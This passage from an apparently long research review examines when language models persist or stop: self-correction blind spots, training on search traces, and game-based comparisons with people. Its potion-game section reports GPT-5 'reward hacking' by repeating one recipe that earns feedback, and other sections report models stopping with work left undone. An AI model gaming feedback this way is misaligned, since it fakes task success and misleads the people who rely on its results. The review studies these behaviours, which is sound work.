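1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent, which is a proportion, not a difference in percentage points. A model with an average blind spot that corrected 80 out of 100 mistakes in users' messages would correct about 28 of the same mistakes in its own replies. The models varied a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6 per cent of the mistakes in its replies, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, recovered from 0.4 per cent.

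Without examples of correction, these models tend to commit to a first attempt even when they could identify its mistakes. That is the opposite of persistent optimization. It isn't satisficing either, because they stop at answers they would correct in a user's message.

The 64.5 per cent figure does not measure how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use, because the tested models had not made the mistakes themselves. Tsui also collected answers in which three small models had made mistakes and left them uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. In those cases they could have caught the mistake the first time, but in the other 90 per cent or so they may not have known enough to do better.

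### Correction words in post-training data

To find out where the blind spot comes from, Tsui counted how often seven expressions that commonly introduce a correction, including "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", appear in post-training datasets. Some of the datasets come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Collection | Median per example | 95th percentile |
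|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary collections, such as OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts, from reasoning models | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3, from reasoning models | 170 | 278 |

At least three-quarters of the examples in each ordinary collection contain none of the seven expressions. The contrast with OpenThoughts3 is partly due to length, because Tsui counted expressions per example and reasoning models write much longer texts. Many uses of "However" also don't correct anything. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) adjusts for length by counting a similar list of phrases per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but warns that this is a surface measure and not a count of real revisions.

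Tsui's stronger evidence comes from training Llama 3.1 8B, which had one of the largest blind spots, on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts. Its blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent across the three sets of problems. On the school maths problems, its accuracy after a mistake in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the traces were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself across subjects.

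The 76.0 per cent figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the training, because on two of the three sets the model also became worse at correcting the user, which shrinks the blind spot. If its accuracy on users' mistakes in school maths had stayed at 65.2 per cent instead of falling to 55.6, its blind spot there would have been 44 per cent instead of 35.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot even more, by an average of 89.3 per cent across the 14 models, without further training. The models must already have been able to reconsider an answer and lacked only a cue. Tsui suggests that they learned from ordinary text, during their first stage of training, that people tend to reconsider after such words. This fits the evidence that public text contains many admissions of failure, even if it rarely preserves the failed attempts.

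Tsui also found that a model's internal activity differs consistently depending on whether a mistake is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's message raised Llama's accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Adding "Wait" also worked, but it barely shifted the activity in this direction, so at least two separate processes seem to affect whether a model corrects itself.

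Tsui attributes the problem to a preference for polished, error-free answers among the people who write and rate post-training examples, which then carries over to AI-written examples. This is the argument about finished records, applied to post-training instead of web text. The experiments do not show what the web text contributes, because Tsui tested no base models. The success of the correction traces also does not prove that their absence caused the blind spot, since a remedy can work without removing the original cause. Still, the experiments give good evidence that a model trained mostly on polished answers can end up correcting itself too little.

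### Learning from a whole search

Tsui's traces show a model recovering from a mistake. Records of entire searches, some of which never succeed, also include the dead ends. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used such records to train small language models from scratch on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18 can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98.

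Gandhi and colleagues ran simple search programs on 500,000 of these puzzles and wrote out each search as text. One search for the puzzle above starts with 74 − 44 = 30, lists several ways to continue, then moves to other branches. They trained one model on the searches and a second on only the correct steps for the same puzzles. The second model closely resembles one trained on finished texts.

The model trained on searches solved 51.3 per cent of new puzzles, compared with 25.7 per cent for the model trained on correct steps, even though only 57 per cent of the searches contained a solution and all of the second model's examples did. Here too, leaving out the failed attempts produced a model that searched less. A model trained only on correct steps has no examples of recovering from a bad one, so it is likely to fail if its first step is wrong.

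The other 43 per cent of the searches, about 214,500, failed. Every puzzle had a solution, but the programs skipped branches that looked unpromising. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that this kept the searches short enough for the model's limited context, though it meant that fewer puzzles were solved. Successful searches end with a statement that the program has reached the goal, but failed ones have no closing statement. The training text therefore contains many examples of stopping without success, with no label marking them as giving up and no reason given.

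This collection kept successes and failures in their real proportions, which an imitator would need to learn how often the programs gave up. The next stage of training left out the failures. Gandhi and colleagues had the model attempt puzzles from its training set, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 attempts that reached the target. After three rounds, it solved a further 5 per cent of the new puzzles. Using reinforcement learning instead of this fine-tuning, with a reward based on both correctness and length, added about 6 per cent. The improved models also solved roughly 36 per cent of a sample of puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve.

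Keeping only the successful attempts is selection on completion, which in the earlier ten-stage example produced a system that never quit. Here, the effect on persistence is unclear. The improved models reached their solutions in fewer steps than before, so they searched more efficiently on the puzzles they solved. We can't tell whether they also became more persistent, because Gandhi and colleagues give step counts only for correct solutions and don't report how long the models continued on puzzles they failed to solve.

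Two later projects produce their own examples of backtracking. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes training examples that contain a wrong step, then a special backtracking marker, then the correct continuation. It keeps only examples whose final answer is correct and whose reasoning passes a check, so every error in them is followed by a recovery.

In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model learns to issue a command that names an earlier point to return to and gives a reason, such as an invalid move in a puzzle. The command clearly marks one approach as abandoned, but it also sends the model back to try another. In one version, the software also deletes the failed branch from the text the model can see, leaving a tidy record that doesn't show how often the model has failed. People tend to lower their aspiration level after repeated failures, but a model that cannot see its failures has no basis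 for doing the same.

### Why rewards strengthen retrying

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how examples like these affect later reinforcement learning. They gave the same Countdown training to two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. After training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Before training, Qwen already did more backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working) and more verification (checking results).

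To test whether these behaviours explained the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 puzzle attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed them, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. Llama then did about as well as Qwen. Attempts that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers helped just as much. Fine-tuning on padding of the same length, with no reasoning in it, left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so the benefit did not come merely from writing more.

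The researchers also had a larger model count instances of these behaviours in each of 200,000 pretraining documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They report that backtracking and verification "appear infrequently", even though mathematicians spend much of their time working through problems. This further supports the premise that finished texts leave out failed attempts.

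A count can also be low because the page contains no problem to solve, not because someone has removed the failures. A Hugging Face user, Asap7772, has posted similar labels for OpenWebMath pages under the title *open web math raw 900001 933334*. One page, about the mathematician Alan Weinstein's work on groupoids, is labelled as having no backtracking and no problem to solve. A better measure would count failed attempts only on pages where somebody is trying to solve something.

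Gandhi and colleagues then varied the pretraining text. They made two collections of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that contained the four behaviours they were studying and the other from documents that contained few or none. They trained a copy of Llama on each collection, then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The copy trained on more of the behaviours ended up performing about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

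This is fairly direct evidence that the amount of visible problem-solving in pretraining text affects what training with rewards can later produce. However, an AI system had rewritten the documents as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and for one collection it was instructed to include the behaviours. The experiment therefore shows more about what a model can learn from visible reasoning than about what it would learn from people's real notes and drafts.

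When the first examples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. Backtracking often appears in them, but giving up on a puzzle never does, so a reward for solving puzzles cannot strengthen giving up, however often people give up in the pretraining text.

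In this experiment, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and either could earn a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. Admitting defeat could therefore never score higher than guessing in the right format.

The essay writer abandoned her first two essays and started a third, which is backtracking. She then stopped revising and submitted the third, although she disliked the ending. Traces of backtracking can teach a model to start another essay, but they contain no example of submitting one that the model could still improve.

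### Learning from people's edits

Records of people at work might be a better place to look for human moderation than search programs and AI-written attempts. Le and colleagues fine-tuned language models on ScholaWrite, their log of students writing papers. None of the log's labels marks a decision to stop, so a model trained on them to predict a writer's next action can never predict that the writer has finished.

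Adding such a label would not help much. The log covers only five projects, so the label would provide at most five examples of deciding that a paper was done, about one for every 12,300 edits, and all of them would come from completed papers. The students also stopped at the end of each working session, but that doesn't mean they had decided the paper was good enough.

Google's coding tool learned from a much larger record of this kind. It writes a skeleton before adding features, which suggests that a model can learn the order in which people work by training on their edits. Edits are less useful for learning when to stop, because every edit in a programmer's history shows the work continuing. A tool trained to predict the next edit will always suggest one, unless its training data also includes moments when programmers looked at the code and changed nothing.

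### Thoughts reconstructed from finished texts

Records of people's work in progress are scarce, so some researchers have models generate the missing part. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a published text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. They split mathematical web pages into chunks, showed GPT-4o-mini each chunk with the one that followed, and had it write the thoughts that might have led from the first to the second. They then trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the pages and the thoughts together.

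On MATH, a standard set of contest problems, the model scored 25.4 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the pages alone. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages gave 19.4 per cent, so a large part of the gain came from spelling out the reasoning in some form. In further experiments, the model trained on thoughts it had written itself, then wrote better ones, and its performance improved over at least three rounds.

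Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to general web text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They inserted up to 32 explanations into each document, each deriving the rest of the document from the part before it. They estimated that a model trained without such additions would have needed 1.8 times as much real text to predict new web pages equally well.

Neither method is meant to recover why an author stopped writing. Ruan and colleagues asked for missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. Kim and colleagues put their 32 explanations between 33 pieces of text, so none comes after the last piece, where the author would have decided the document was finished.

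Asking for the author's reasons for stopping would not solve the problem, because many different histories can lead to the same text. Let X be a finished text and Z₁ and Z₂ two accounts of how its author produced it. By Bayes' rule,

p(Z₁ | X) / p(Z₂ | X) = [p(X | Z₁) / p(X | Z₂)] × [p(Z₁) / p(Z₂)].

The one-draft and nine-draft authors produce finished work that looks the same, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the choice between their histories depends entirely on the prior probabilities, p(Z₁) and p(Z₂). A model that reconstructs thoughts gets these probabilities from its training. If it was trained mostly on polished work, the thoughts it reconstructs may well be polished too.

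Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried to make the reconstruction more human, with hesitations, decisions and self-checks as well as background knowledge. In one example, the published proof is a single statement that the result follows immediately from the definitions. In the thoughts the model wrote, the mathematician considers using the definitions directly and adds, "that should be enough". The model made up this decision to stop. The real mathematician may have written a full proof and cut it, or been short of space.

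The invented mathematician also pauses to ask, "Wait, does this really follow from the definitions?" and concludes that it does. In another example, a judge about to remove confidential details from a decision wonders whether any exceptions apply, and thinks not. Since the thoughts have to lead to the published text, any doubt has to end in approval of that text or in a change that produces it. Training on such thoughts could teach a model to hesitate briefly and then justify what it was going to write anyway.

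Training on reconstructed thoughts still improved the model's answers. Ishibashi and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B on scientific and technical texts, with and without the thoughts, and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. It scored 69.1 per cent when trained with the thoughts and 67.3 per cent when trained without them. The gain was largest on the hardest questions.

The model also wrote more reasoning for hard questions than for easy ones. Ishibashi and colleagues think it learned this because longer source texts came with longer thoughts. Varying effort with need is one element of moderation, but it differs from deciding that a question isn't worth the effort. That decision is hard to observe on MMLU, because each question comes with a short list of answers and a model can always pick one.

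### What would teach a model to give up?

Most of this training neglects two ways a model could stop. It could stop early by accepting an answer without further checks, or abstain by saying that it has no reliable answer. Researchers have begun to study unnecessary checking. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) includes instructions for detecting unnecessary backtracking, such as trying to fix something that isn't an error or changing strategy without good reason. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines bursts of backtracking in 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 contest problems. Such labels could help developers train a model to stop once it has the right answer, but they would not teach it what to do when it can't find one.

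Abstaining needs a different reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w, and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering scores p − w(1 − p) on average, so abstaining is better when

p < w/(1 + w).

If w is 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, but if w is 0, it should always guess. Under this reward, a model can benefit from admitting it can't answer, but it also has to estimate its own chance of success, which is hard for a model that overlooks its own mistakes.

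The choice of practice problems also matters for a model that can keep trying. Suppose 80 per cent of puzzles have a solution, each attempt at a solvable puzzle has a one in five chance of success, and the model gets 1 point for a solution but loses 0.05 points for each attempt. Each failure makes it more likely that the puzzle is impossible.

| Failures so far | Chance that the puzzle is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
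|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 57% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 22% | 4.3% |

Another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success exceeds 5 per cent, so the best policy is to give up after twelve failures. If every puzzle in training has a solution, as in *Stream of Search*, the next attempt always has a 20 per cent chance. The best policy is then never to give up, unless the penalty for an attempt exceeds 0.2. A model that learned this policy would keep trying an impossible puzzle indefinitely. To teach a model to stop, developers therefore need to include problems in training that it cannot solve, and let it see how often it has failed.

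Training of this kind would teach a model to search optimally, but people may not settle that way. If the developers set the cost at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same model would give up only after 20 failures. To make it stop where people do, they would have to find out what a further attempt is worth to people, or collect examples of people giving up partway through. Franco and colleagues gathered evidence of this kind from 26 researchers, who explained why they had never written up a study, but 26 accounts are far too few to train a model.

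## Do language models stop sooner or later than people, and which training makes them do so?

Language models often stop exploring sooner than people do, but some stay with a chosen goal longer. The result depends on the model, the task and sometimes the wording. Researchers have seldom compared models with people on the same task, and have even more rarely compared differently trained versions of one model, so we know more about how models behave than about why.

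### Brewing potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players choose their own goals. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew, then picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns only whether the recipe worked. There are 12 ordered ways to pick two of four ingredients and 24 ways to order all four, so a player who keeps track of failed attempts can find any recipe within 24 attempts.

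After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player has 144 turns to brew whatever she likes. She then takes a surprise test in which she is asked for each potion four times. Nobody offered the human players extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so they could have made the same potion 144 times without losing anything.

The researchers had data from 175 people who had played an interactive version. They ran each of five models 50 times on a text version, with earlier turns included in the prompt. One of the five, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict what people will do. In the table, the number of potions in regular use is calculated from the published averages for variety. It would be six for a player who chose all the potions equally often.

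| Player | Same potion as on the previous turn | Potions in regular use | Correct in free play | Correct in surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in cycles. Many tested ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, the first with the second, then the first with the third, so they had to remember only the last recipe they tried. None of the models searched this way as often as people did.

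GPT-5 usually found one recipe and repeated it. In a typical run, it was correct on almost every free turn but then scored 17 per cent in the test, as would a player who knew only one of the six recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model exploited a known way to get positive feedback. It also fits Simon's description of satisficing, because GPT-5 stopped looking once it found an option that worked. People went on to learn other recipes, although nobody had asked them to.

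Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choice of potion just as often, but otherwise behaved very differently. It strongly favoured the first potion on the list, and in at least half its runs it brewed no potion correctly in 144 turns. Since no potion has more than 24 possible recipes and Claude rarely changed potions, it must have repeated recipes that had already failed. Unlike Simon's choosers, Claude seldom responded to failure by lowering its aspiration level or finding new options.

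Claude's success depended partly on how the game was presented. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude's success in free play rose from 7 to 45 per cent. With invented words in place of the potions, it was 17 per cent. Claude still repeated its goal on more than 90 per cent of turns in both versions.

Making the models reason before each choice had no consistent effect on repetition. GPT-5 repeated its potion even more often, on 98 per cent of turns, but Qwen's rate fell from 94 to 69 per cent and Gemini's from 53 to 30 per cent. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that Gemini found the recipes faster and spent the remaining turns rotating through them. Telling GPT-5 and Qwen to act like a student in a psychology study barely changed how often they repeated a potion.

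The researchers also let a later model, GPT-5.4, play on a web page like the one people had used. It repeated its potion on 84 per cent of turns and often repeated the recipe too, whether or not the recipe had worked. So the text format is unlikely to be the main reason models behaved differently from people, although GPT-5.4 may have had trouble using the page.

### When a better goal appears

No goal in the potion game is clearly better than the others, so switching goals is largely a matter of taste. Molinaro and colleagues therefore also used a game from a 2024 study by Holton and colleagues, in which sticking with a goal can be a measurable mistake. The player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). On every turn she sees how many of each are on offer and takes one of the offers. Taking the same animal as before adds to the net, but switching empties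 it before the new offer goes in. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so switching is often best even when the net is partly full.

The researchers measured persistence by how valuable switching had to be before the player was equally likely to switch or stay. A perfect player would score zero. A positive score means staying too long, and a negative one means switching too soon. They ran each model 40 times.

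| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People stayed too long, a pattern psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy. Gemini and Qwen stayed about as long as people did, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Claude switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and just once in each. The researchers shuffled the list of offers on every turn, so Claude wasn't simply taking the first one.

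People are therefore a poor standard of moderation in this game. A model that copied them perfectly from complete records, including every abandoned net, would also hold on to bad goals. Only GPT-5 and Claude were more persistent than people, although Gemini and Qwen also stayed longer than they should have.

Greater persistence did not make the models more successful. GPT-5 filled fewer nets than people because it switched too late, although it was about as good as they were at picking the best alternative when it did switch. Qwen was about as persistent as people but also filled fewer nets, because it chose worse alternatives.

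Holton and colleagues had published their data, and Molinaro and colleagues concede that Gemini may have seen it in training. If so, Gemini's resemblance to people would be weaker evidence of a general human-like tendency, but it would be an example of a model learning, from a process trace, when people abandon a goal.

Both games have a fixed structure that no player can leave early. They measure when a player gives up one goal for another, but not when she decides that her work is good enough or that she should stop altogether.

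### Stopping with work left to do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did let models decide when to stop. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, and a strong one that does half the job is not. Their score is

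(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result),

where the achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random blocks give an average of 15 centimetres, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18, and its towers actually average 17. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

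The researchers found the achievable result by testing each skill on its own and simulating how well a model with those skills could do. They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five blocks. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers told the models they could measure repeatedly to get a better estimate.

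Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One measurement is often not enough. If two blocks are 9 and 10 centimetres tall and a model measures each once, the shorter one has a 23 per cent chance of appearing taller. With four measurements of each, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block was taller than that. Much as a programmer leaves a "TODO" comment, the model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but added "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor set of towers.

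The models also tended to accept their first idea. When arranging the blocks into two towers of similar height, some needed a nudge before they reliably recognized that their first arrangement might not be the best. They were better at carrying out a plan despite interruptions. In one task, the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still performed nearly as well as their abilities allowed.

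Everitt and colleagues tested how models respond to a setback by asking them to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on goal-directedness were also more likely to rebuild, except for the Gemini models, which suggests that persistence is a fairly general trait of a model. Psychologists measure people's persistence in a similar way, by timing how long they work on anagrams that may have no solution. Everitt and colleagues found that models stopped before making full use of their abilities, but they tested no people, so their results don't show whether people would have stopped sooner or later.

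Stopping early may also have been reasonable if extra steps carried a penalty that the researchers didn't count. They mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that had learned to avoid extra steps might stop measuring early, like the author for whom stopping at 0.8 was optimal.

The researchers also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, so some of the runs in which a model carried on for too long are missing. Smaller models failed to finish occasionally and larger ones rarely, so the exclusion probably had little effect on the main finding. Some weaker models also got stuck measuring the same block again and again. Everitt and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a count of measurements whether a model is repeating itself out of habit or deliberately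 trying to be accurate.

### Too early and too late on the same task

A model can make both mistakes on the same kind of task. *SimulCost* (2026) describes a test in which models choose settings for physics simulations, such as how fine the grid should be. The model has to find settings at which the simulation converges, meaning roughly that finer ones would hardly change the result. Finer settings take more computing time, and the model must not use too much of it in the search.

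Experts read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs to see what had gone wrong. Sometimes a model stopped as soon as the simulation converged and ignored signs that another solution would use less computation. Other times a model converged early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although its instructions had made clear that every attempt added to the total computation. The second error is almost purely persistent optimization, since the model already had a result that met the standard. *SimulCost* attributes such errors to poor judgement of when a result is good enough to stop.

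Models that do keep searching may search in the wrong places. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compares three models with other methods of finding the lowest point of an unknown function. The models searched greedily, trying long sequences of nearby points that covered little of the space. This worked when there were many good solutions, but when the best solution was isolated, all three did worse than CMA-ES, a standard optimization algorithm. Some managers in Wall's simulations got stuck in a similar way, by making nearby improvements until they reached a local optimum.

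*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports how often this kind of search stalls. Each model had 60 runs, and in each run the software prompted it for new solutions 200 times in a row. A run counted as stagnant when the model kept giving valid answers without improving the result. This happened in 16 runs with Qwen3.5, 5 with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek-V4 (12 per cent overall), and in none of the runs with conventional programs.

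These models continued for 200 rounds because the software kept prompting them. The same applies to any agent run by a program that keeps calling the model until some condition is met. The agent may look persistent because of the program, even if the model would have stopped after one answer.

### Drifting past a target

The studies so far involve goals for which more is better, or at least not worse. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) also tested goals that a model can overshoot, to check the common assumption that language models are safer than systems trained by reward because they predict text instead of persistently optimizing.

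Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini went through four simple simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps each. In the simplest, the model has to keep a bodily quantity near a target by deciding how many potatoes to eat. Random changes push the quantity up or down, and when it is too high, the model has to wait without eating. The second simulation has two such quantities that don't affect each other. In the third, the model harvests up to ten units a step and divides them between two goals, each of which yields less reward the more the model has already collected for it. In the fourth, the model harvests potatoes that grow back faster when more are left in the ground.

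Both models did well with a single quantity and waited without trouble when it was too high. With two quantities, they often handled both for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began to eat more and more for the second quantity, which ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. The model continued even though the rewards at each step penalized the excess.

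When the two goals had shrinking rewards, both models similarly tended to put everything into one and neglect the other. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't prevent every failure. This table shows three of the published runs.

| Run | Collected for goal A | Collected for goal B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no hint | 1,076 | 154 | 1,230 |
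| GPT-4o mini, with hint | 125 | 1,105 | 1,230 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with hint | 659 | 571 | 1,230 |

It is unclear how common such failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the raw data and a selection of bad runs but no failure rates, because they wanted to classify the failures, not rank the models. In a separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that some trials went well to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. They did not test human players either. Presumably few people would eat 325 potatoes in one step when already thousands over their target, but people might well get bored and careless over 100 steps.

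Other researchers have seen models fail to recover in longer tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 study by Backlund and Petersson in which models ran a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop from which it rarely escaped. They also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which models playing simulated slot machines chased their losses as human gamblers do. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own targets and bets.

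### Is a runaway model optimizing?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe their models as resembling runaway optimizers. The models did keep pursuing a quantity long after a sensible person would have stopped, but several details suggest that they weren't optimizing anything.

The models had instructions to "optimise for the best rewards", and a model that did so would have kept both quantities near their targets. In the harvesting task, all three runs in the table collected the same total, so the lopsided runs collected no more by neglecting a goal. For example, if the reward were the logarithm of the amount collected for each goal, the nearly balanced run would have earned about a third more than Claude's lopsided run and over 40 per cent more than GPT-4o mini's.

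A model maximizing something other than the reward, such as the second bodily quantity, could have asked for a million potatoes at once, because the supply was unlimited and the model could name any number. GPT-4o mini's choices instead look like a model continuing a number sequence. It ate 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 potatoes on successive steps. Later it ate 80, spent one step on the other quantity, and resumed at 85. In the harvesting run, its choices for the two goals went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until they reached 0 and 10, where they stayed for the rest of the run.

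The simulation with regrowing potatoes gives similar evidence. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting two, three and four potatoes in turn, and the stock returned to its maximum of 20 after every step. It could have taken at least four each time and the stock would still have recovered fully, so it was not maximizing its harvest.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer self-imitation as one of four possible explanations. The model's earlier actions are in its prompt, and because it was trained to continue text, it may increasingly copy its own recent pattern instead of following the original instructions. In its abstract, one version of *BioBlue* gives only this explanation and acknowledges that self-imitation doesn't explain why the problem arises only with more than one objective.

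Copying could produce single-minded behaviour without any goal. Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses each with a probability proportional to the square of its count, with both counts starting at one. At first, the agent is equally likely to choose either action. It then repeats its first choice with probability 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.54, so in about 54 per cent of runs the agent never tries the other action. An observer might mistake this repetition for a strong preference.

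Self-imitation doesn't explain everything, because a model that copies its own past should also copy good behaviour, and these models usually began well. Something has to break the good pattern first. In the task with two quantities, the right action changes with each random push, so a good history contains no simple sequence to continue. A chance run of rising numbers may be the first clear pattern to appear. Researchers could test this by removing the earlier actions from the prompt, since Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks did not strictly require them. If the models then stayed near their targets, copying would be the likely cause.

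A model that continues its own pattern could have learned to do so from any text with regular patterns, including drafts and lists of failed attempts. It has not inherited an author's persistence from finished texts.

### Where the persistence comes from

Every model in these experiments had some training beyond predicting ordinary text, so none of the results isolates the effect of training on text. The differences between models also make any simple explanation less likely. Developers now routinely train such systems with reinforcement learning, yet in the fishing game Gemini behaved much like people, while Claude almost never let go.

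Centaur comes closest to a test of what process traces might teach, because its training data recorded people's choices in experiments as they made them. If such records were enough to teach a model to persist about as long as people do, Centaur should have resembled people more than the other models did. But it left its goals too soon in the fishing game and filled about half as many nets as people. It also often gave answers that weren't among the options, and the researchers had to ask it again, so its leaving early may be partly due to a general difficulty in following the task. A fair test would also run the model Centaur was built from through the same games.

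Centaur's results also depended heavily on temperature, a setting unrelated to training that controls how a model chooses its next word. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each possible word with the probability it has assigned to that word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. When Molinaro and colleagues lowered Centaur's temperature from 1 to 0 in the potion game, the share of turns on which it repeated its potion rose from 35 to 99 per cent. Gemini's share rose only from 53 to 61 per cent.

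A perfect imitator could show the same change. People repeated their potion on 54 per cent of turns, which leaves an average of about 9 per cent for each of the other five potions. If a model had learned only these averages and always chose the most likely option, it would never switch potions.

The same reasoning applies to giving up. Suppose people again have a 10 per cent chance of quitting a long project at each stage, and a model learns this rate exactly from a record that includes every abandoned project. At a temperature of 1, the model would quit as often as people do. At 0, it would never quit, because carrying on is always more likely than quitting. After 22 stages, about nine out of ten people would have given up and the model would still be working. It would stop only if it reached a stage where more than half of the remaining people quit. A model can therefore be much more persistent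 than people even if its training data wasn't selected for completed projects. Training that makes the most probable option even more probable would have a similar effect at any temperature.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more or less persistent. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite a 2025 study by Schmied and colleagues that tested models before and after reinforcement learning. The models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before the training, they settled too early on whichever option had done best so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more. The reward here made up for a lack of persistence in searching that earlier training had left in place. Everitt and colleagues likewise cite a 2023 study by Hong and colleagues in which ordinary language models did not steer a conversation towards any goal of their own.

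This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. A model may learn from text to try another approach, and the reward may then determine how often it does so. But Schmied and colleagues studied only whether models explore more, which is different from refusing to stop.

How the reward combines goals may also matter. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers combine several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by adding up weighted scores, and they cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues that did so. If a model can divide ten units between two goals and gets a fixed reward per unit for each, it scores highest by putting all ten into the goal with the higher rate. If the reward is instead ln A + ln B, where A and B are the amounts collected so far, one more unit adds about 1/A or 1/B, so it should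 go to the goal with the smaller total. A model trained mostly on fixed rewards per unit might learn to neglect one of two goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not train any models to test this idea, and the number sequences in their data fit the self-imitation explanation better.

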